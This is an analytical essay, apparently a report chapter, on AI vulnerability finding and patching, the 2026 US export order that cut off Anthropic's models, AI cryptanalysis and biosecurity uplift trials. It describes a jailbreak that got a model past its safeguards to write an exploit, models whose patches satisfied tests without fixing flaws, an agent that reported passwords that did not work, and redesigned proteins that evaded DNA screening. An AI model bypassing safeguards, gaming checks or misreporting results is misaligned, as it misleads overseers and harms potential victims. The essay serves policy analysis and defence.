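In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends free vulnerability reports straight from the model, without human review, to open-source projects that join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its reviewers had managed to check only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service solves Anthropic's review problem by passing the checking to maintainers.

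The early results from curl, the data-transfer library in which Mythos Preview had found little, support that objection. Its developers had published 34 of the reports by early November. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may get more from the service. Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

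### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla pays engineers to maintain Firefox, and the browser updates automatically. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150.

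The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla believes an elite human researcher could have found any one of the bugs, but no human team could have found them all so quickly. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thinks the number of defects is finite and defenders can finally find them all. That would be the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where searching is thorough enough to favour the defender.

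Firefox had not reached that point by November, when a new version fixed almost 100 more vulnerabilities, about half of them serious. Better models may be finding flaws that earlier ones missed, or new code may be adding more. The release notes don't show which explanation is right.

Microsoft has fixed even more vulnerabilities. A year ago it fixed about 100 a month, but in October 2026 it fixed 1,413, more than in any full year before 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counted another 1,093 in November and more than 5,100 for the year. Microsoft credits AI for the increase.

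These patches create work for Microsoft's business customers, who often test each update before installing it in case it breaks other software. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports warnings that the huge batches are straining these companies' security teams. A home computer that updates automatically gets the extra patches almost immediately, but a hospital with old medical software may fall further behind.

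Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a similar product for businesses, which traces how data moves through a customer's code, explains each suspected flaw and proposes a patch. In its first three weeks, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they moved this fast largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. The figure is only loosely comparable with the number of open-source patches, because Anthropic didn't break down the customers' flaws by severity.

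### Getting AI to write the repair

Maintainers have less to do when a bug report includes a working fix. The security firm Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's defensive programme, Project Daybreak. By late October it had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases, and maintainers had accepted 466 fixes. That is 23% of the reports and almost seven fixes per codebase, compared with 12% and fewer than one for Anthropic.

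Most of the bugs on Patch the Planet's public list come with a proposed fix. This probably helps get them fixed, as does concentrating on a small number of projects. But the two programmes search different software and count reports differently, and many of Patch the Planet's listed bugs are in one network-analysis tool, Scapy.

Software can also attempt to find and patch flaws without people. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a demonstration that AI can do both. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

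A patch can pass its tests without fixing the vulnerability. Researchers at the password company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six difficult real vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a low success rate. The models often blocked one way to exploit the flaw but not others, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying mistake.

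The study covered only six hard cases, so it doesn't show how well AI repairs ordinary flaws, and both companies have since released stronger models. But it does give maintainers a good reason to read an AI-written patch before accepting it, so the attention people can give to review still limits repairs, even when the code costs nothing.

### What attackers did in the meantime

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

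Even at that steady percentage, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year are more reassuring. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that new CVEs had risen by 45% but exploited vulnerabilities by only 5 to 10%. Those figures predate the autumn surge, whose effect is still unclear because attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication.

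Garrity suggests that the number of attackers is limited and that they return to products they already know. If so, a shortage of flaws never held them back, and finding thousands more would make little difference to them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a narrower list of exploited vulnerabilities, which included only about 0.2% of the year's CVEs by November. Of those, 44% were in remote-access tools, IT management software and devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. A security team with too many patches to install could reasonably start there.

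In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Garrity thinks attackers are probably moving faster, though defenders may also be noticing attacks sooner. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure fell from 29% to 23%. Someone who installs patches within a month would have avoided many of these attacks, but no patching schedule would have helped with those that came on or before the day of disclosure.

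Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let outsiders read a site's database. VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally be evidence that the defensive work succeeded, since a flaw is less useful to criminals once the software's maintainers have patched it.

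The well-documented cases of criminals and spies using AI haven't depended on newly discovered flaws. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand money. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with ordinary hacking tools, but it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

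Anthropic could describe these attacks because it monitors how its models are used. Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a criminal's computer, so the known cases are a minimum.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Some tools prevent an entire class of mistake instead of repairing one at a time.

C and C++ programs manage memory themselves. An error can make a program write past the end of the space reserved for some data, or keep using space after releasing it. Attackers can often use either error to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, either by blocking the faulty program from being built or by stopping it before it does damage. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records on Anthropic's public list in November were for memory errors of this kind.

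Google's Android provides the best evidence that switching to memory-safe languages reduces memory errors. Google began moving new Android code to these languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. That share fell to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws increased.

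Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Memory errors are concentrated in recently written code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. Once new code stopped adding many errors, the total fell year after year. This took about as long as the spread of HTTPS. Only devices that get new versions of Android are protected.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors. The wolfSSL flaw, for instance, was a failure to check certificates properly, and a programmer could make the same mistake in Rust. Rust also lets programmers bypass its checks where necessary, and Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, a program written mainly in Rust.

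Formal verification can also cover logic errors. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A small program checks every step of the proof. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. DARPA later sponsored a test in which seL4 separated the parts of an unmanned helicopter's computer. Professional hackers started with control of one part but could not break into the flight controls.

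Formal verification remains rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. AI could greatly reduce that work, and its mistakes would matter less than they do in an ordinary patch because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so people would still have to specify correctly what the program should do.

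### Which defences could spread like HTTPS

Android's move to memory-safe languages comes closest to repeating the success of HTTPS. It prevents most errors of one class, and because Google made the decision, phone users only had to accept updates. Automatic browser updates reach people just as easily, but each patch fixes only one flaw. Formal verification blocks many kinds of attack but so far protects only small pieces of software.

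Reporting flaws to open-source maintainers is the case least like the adoption of HTTPS, because thousands of separate people have to act on the reports. Automated flaw-finding gives maintainers more work, whereas Let's Encrypt spared website owners work by automating certificates. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) makes the same point about poor AI-generated reports, which take almost no effort to produce but a good deal to check.

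Glasswing's budget favours finding vulnerabilities over fixing them. Alongside its $100 million in model credits, Anthropic promised only $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). The credits pay mainly for searching, while the donations can pay people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with reports.

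Hospitals and utilities need more help installing patches than finding flaws. Better flaw-finding would not have prevented the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Nor would it prevent attacks that don't involve a software flaw. In 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, through a remote-access system that didn't require a second form of identification.

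Nouri wants the US government to give small utilities, schools and local governments tested tools, instructions and public support. The European Union is relying more on manufacturers. From December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act is due to require them to provide security updates for connected products, usually for at least five years, though buyers may still have to pay someone to install the updates.

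American water companies have resisted a legal duty of this sort. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged the requirement in court, partly because of the cost to small suppliers, and the agency withdrew it that October.

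## Restricting AI models in 2026 and the comparison with encryption

Many organisations take months to install security fixes, which is a reason to keep the AI models that are best at hacking away from attackers in the meantime. Until June 2026, American AI companies decided how long to hold such models back. Then the US government made that decision for Anthropic by imposing export controls, the kind of law it had used against encryption in the 1990s. It lifted the controls after 18 days.

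### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version, in the United States or abroad.

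The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Most export controls are published rules that apply to every exporter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two powers behind the letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

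The letter fit these powers poorly. The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software was not an export, because customers receive no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

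Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both versions for everyone. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A foreign employee could use Fable 5 through one of these without dealing with Anthropic.

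### The jailbreak behind the order

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department didn't explain any of this in its letter. Officials at first gave Anthropic only spoken evidence, and Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

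Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5 for those tasks.

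This doesn't fully answer the government's worry. Someone who gets past a safeguard to find an easy flaw might use the same trick to find a hard one, and behind Fable 5's safeguards was a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anthropic's reply depends on how the safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each conversation and block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests and, beyond those, a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It then grades jailbreaks by how far they reach:

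- A minor jailbreak recovers work that the classifiers block mainly as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the first group and said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had an obvious commercial interest in that judgement, but it also reported that government testers at CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the public evidence doesn't explain why the government needed to cut off every foreign user at once.

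### How the government backed down

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start, because the government knew who these users were. OpenAI released its next model to a similar small group first, at the government's request.

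The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The new arrangement was formally voluntary, but Anthropic had reason to fear another order if it didn't cooperate.

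The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could do the same work. The government could still have argued that the score was too low, but it would have had to give reasons.

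### What the order cost defenders

American infrastructure operators lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. Nobody has published a count of the repairs delayed by the loss of access. The number may be small, because defenders could still use older models and already had far more reports of flaws than open-source maintainers could handle. A company fixing its own code had more to lose, since it could act on whatever the model found.

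The new classifier has a longer-lasting drawback. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. People who do security work are especially likely to have harmless requests flagged, because looking for flaws in their own software resembles looking for flaws in someone else's.

Anthropic objected that the government's standard would stop almost all new releases if officials applied it to every company, because nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Ten days before the Commerce Department's order, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for companies and officials to work together on new models.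 The department acted before that process was ready.

### Where the comparison with encryption holds

The June order was aimed at foreigners but also limited what Americans could use, as the older export controls had. In the 1990s many companies sold weak encryption to Americans because maintaining a separate foreign version was too much trouble. In 2026 Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

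Officials in both periods also had trouble separating good uses from bad ones. Like a cipher, a model that finds flaws in code can serve honest users or criminals, so limiting the strength of either tool weakens it for both groups.

Restrictions can also send customers to foreign suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. They argue that the United States taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI, much as software companies warned in the 1990s that foreigners would buy their encryption elsewhere.

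Graylin and Rosenwasser have better evidence that the order affected marketing than that it caused lost business. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order could have affected only when and how the company announced it. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth came before June, and low prices could explain much of it. GLM-5.2 was also not a substitute for Mythos 5, since it was about as good at hacking as closed models from February. As in the 1990s, the warning about foreign competition is plausible, but nobody has measured the loss.

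The restrictions mostly burdened people who obey the law. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models, work out which employees were foreign nationals, and disable or redirect the connections, none of which a criminal would do. American export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they restrict a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and watches for misuse, but not one that publishes its model. If governments regulate only the models they can easily control, they give developers a reason to make their models harder to control.

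### Where it breaks down

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann sent PGP to a couple of friends, who put it on the internet the next day. *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann 2021) dates the decade-long fight over export controls from that upload. By the time investigators took an interest, nobody could get the copies back. In June 2026 Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m., and its customers lost access to the model that day. Access to a model can be cut off through the company that runs it on its own computers, but published mathematics has no comparable point of control.

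A hosted model also allows much finer restrictions. A cipher encrypts whatever its user gives it, but a company hosting a model can refuse one request and answer the next. It can also ban a customer or search old conversations for signs of an attack. Anthropic requires Fable 5's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly for this purpose. This retention reduces privacy, and it resembles key escrow in that a third party holds readable copies. But the government can make use of it without weakening everyone's tools.

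The comparison with encryption is weakest on the kind of harm involved. Encryption mostly protects the person using it, and the police who oppose it object that they can no longer read evidence. A model that writes exploits can directly harm people who have never used it, so restricting it could be justified even if restricting encryption was wrong.

Open-weight models remove much of the advantage of a chokepoint. Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download, could already reproduce the work in Amazon's report. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Even if the Commerce Department had never lifted its order, it could have kept that ability scarce for at most 145 days from 12 June, unless it also persuaded Moonshot, a Beijing company, not to publish. Restricting a hosted model is much easier than restricting a cipher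 at first, but becomes about as hard once somebody publishes a comparable model. Exploit-writing models can still do just as much harm after that, but an American export control can do little about it.

### Are model weights speech?

American courts may protect AI models less than they protected encryption code. The judges in the Bernstein and Junger cases protected source code as a way to exchange ideas, but the Bernstein majority offered no opinion on object code. A model's weights look more like object code, since they are a vast list of numbers that training produced and nobody can follow line by line.

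Researchers study published weights to learn how models work, so a scientist who posts a model for other scientists has some claim to be communicating with them. A company that sells access has a weaker claim to protection for its weights, because its customers never see them. It might argue instead that the model's answers are speech. But the judges in Junger's case accepted that national security can outweigh the protection of code if the government shows a real harm. Such harm is easier to show for a model that breaks into networks than for a professor's encryption program.

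The June order was more vulnerable to challenge on procedure. The Bernstein majority was troubled that officials could refuse licences on vague grounds. The Commerce Department likewise gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, and afterwards kept the option of imposing the requirement again. But a court would consider this First Amendment argument only if it first decided that the order restricted speech. The customer who sued made the simpler argument that Congress had never given the department power over remote access to a model.

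### AI as a test of encryption

Public-key encryption depends on hardness assumptions, the beliefs that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers accept these assumptions because many capable people have tried to solve the problems and failed, so the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of those attempts. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI-driven mathematics might break some of the assumptions.

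AI models had already begun to test cryptographic algorithms. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Full AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its margin of safety. Neither attack affected any system in use, so people learned of HAWK's weakness before they relied on the scheme.

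Some of these claims are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up and takes more work to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the relevant theorem.

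On 30 November Anthropic published further results, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The leading post-quantum standards depend on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, doesn't think the results endanger current systems. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new attack needs an astronomically large quantum computer and applies only to certain structured lattices. Valsorda even found the attack reassuring, because it suggested that AI companies were examining the new standards and had found nothing worse. When a powerful model fails to break an assumption, that is evidence that the assumption is sound, though outsiders can put less weight on it if companies keep some of their results secret.

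### The reported request to pause

By December the companies were keeping some results secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

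Accounts differ on how far the NSA went. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked the two companies to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian describes a Reuters report that the agency had already imposed a shutdown and proposed rules for future work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause. The exact terms of the request remain uncertain because the evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed sources.

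The reason VandeHei gives for a pause is that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. This is a serious argument, because if a company discovers how to break a cipher, a spy who copies its files gets the method without doing the research. A pause limits how much there is to steal while the company improves its security.

Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing weaknesses, because defenders may need time to assess a weakness and replace whatever it affects. But she opposes slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If Americans stop looking, others may find the weakness first, and they may not report it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in cryptography. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, likewise calls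 it unwise to tell AI laboratories to stop such research and doubts that it would work.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval and defended testing their models' ability to break ciphers as good practice. They announced no pause and didn't say whether the government had asked for one. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. So they accepted restrictions on what customers can do and what outsiders can read, while defending their own freedom to look for weaknesses.

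A long pause would come at a bad time because governments and companies are about to move much of the world's traffic to lattice-based encryption, and a flaw in it would do far less damage if discovered before the move than after. The risk of theft is a better reason to confine the work to a small, well-guarded team than to end it. The NSA reportedly wanted something similar for future research, so the two sides may disagree less about secrecy than about who should control the team.

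### What the restrictions bought

The delay from a restriction helps defenders only if the restriction denies attackers something and somebody uses the time. The June order did poorly on both counts. Attackers could already get the help described in Amazon's report from other models, and the order took Anthropic's best model away from defenders too. The order also came with no programme of repairs, although at the rates in the earlier example of adaptation buffers, fast defenders could have protected about 19% of their exposed systems in 18 days, and slow ones about 3%.

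The shutdown did lead to a better classifier and closer cooperation between Anthropic and the government. But Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while the model stayed in use, since the flaw was narrow and the company had a strong commercial reason to fix it. The threat of another shutdown may have led Anthropic to make broader promises to the government, which would help future oversight, but customers who had done nothing wrong lost access to the model.

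Companies' own delays have been more selective. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. The public could still use the model for other work. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes a letter that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had signed a few days earlier, urging organisations to use what they called the "defenders' window". A delay like OpenAI's gives defenders a head start without denying them access, but it depends on companies that are competing for customers.

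In the December episode, secrecy about the methods gave people time to prepare, and they quickly began to use it. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Cloudflare brought forward its full move to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027, and Let's Encrypt now aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February 2027. However, these changes came only after a public warning, and the government and the companies had been talking since the summer. They probably spent some of those months checking the results, but most organisations couldn't prepare during that time because they didn't know about the danger.

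The warning also gave away part of the secret. Valsorda inferred from it the same day that common elliptic curves were the likely problem. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, records that the head of Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, publicly told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Foreign code-breakers now know where to look, even though they don't have the method.

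The remaining time is more useful for protecting signatures than for protecting messages. A forged signature works only while other people's software still trusts the old kind of key, so websites and browsers that switch before an attack becomes practical will be safe from forgery. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and replacing a cipher in 2027 will not protect a message they recorded in 2026.

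## Biological misuse: trials, audits and physical defences

Biology is the hardest case for the claim that defence can replace restriction, because responding too late to a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, whereas replacing a cipher too late exposes old messages. Whether the claim holds for biology depends on how much AI helps a would-be attacker and whether defences could stop or contain an attack soon enough.

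### How much AI helps novices

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the difference AI makes to what someone can do. They usually measure it by comparing people who have AI models with people who have only the internet.

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks without human help. Together, the tasks resembled producing a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use leading AI models with their safety filters off, while the other half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

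AI did seem to help with parts of the work, as the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

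Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills best by watching someone. Many experts think a lack of this hands-on know-how, or tacit knowledge, keeps novices from misusing biology. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on this barrier because they think misuse may require only basic laboratory skills.

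In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation for the trial's result, arguing that the AI models had often given bad advice. They re-examined a task in which participants had to choose materials before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate from 21% to 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

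AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

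The UK's AISI has found more uplift than Hong and colleagues did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported in October 2026 that models AISI had tested struggled to complete one common design task from start to finish.

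*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study that recruited 527 people with a little scientific training to plan whole attacks. Of these, 139 worked on a biological scenario. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model gave no material uplift in biology, but it did for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards in that area before release. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only predictions of what would have worked.

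### What the trials leave out

Each of these trials tested models that developers have since surpassed. Companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was under way, according to an account by a researcher who helped to run it (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers affordable, but people who could organise such a study were scarcer than money. METR wants new trials about every six months.

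Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic didn't conclude that an attack was imminent, but it linked significant research of this kind to states that routinely evade its access controls. A trained team needs less help than a novice, and a small improvement may matter more to it. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

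A large uplift wouldn't raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker would still need motive, materials and luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

Some developers now assess only whether a new model adds to the capabilities people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam with the open-weight Kimi K3 as a planning aid for novices. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. Comparing a model with its predecessors makes sense for a single release, but over many releases, small increases in risk could each pass the test and add up to a large one.

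Restricting AI models is also difficult in biology because many specialised tools are already public. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a survey in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital work, and that physical steps remain a substantial barrier.

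### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the physical DNA. Laboratories usually buy it from companies that make DNA to order, so these companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Their software compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a biologist decides whether the match is a real concern, and the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. The company can then ship the order, refuse it or report it.

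Screening DNA orders affects few honest customers, because most research doesn't involve dangerous sequences. An AI model that refuses questions about viruses hinders many more people, including students and vaccine researchers. Restricting access at DNA suppliers is therefore better than restricting it at chatbots, by the standard Anderljung and Hazell proposed for weighing misuse against legitimate use.

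Suppliers' screening of orders performed badly in a 2023 test. With the FBI's approval, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments could not infect anyone in the form they arrived, and no American law required the companies to screen. The audit shows that a determined customer could then get past most suppliers' checks, but it doesn't measure how many real attackers could have assembled the fragments.

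AI protein-design tools created another gap in screening. Screening software has mostly looked for similarity to known threats, but these tools can rewrite a sequence so that it looks quite different and may still function the same way. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, in a Microsoft-led project, reported in *Science* that they had used such tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins. Screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked privately with the programs' developers on a fix, and the updated software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

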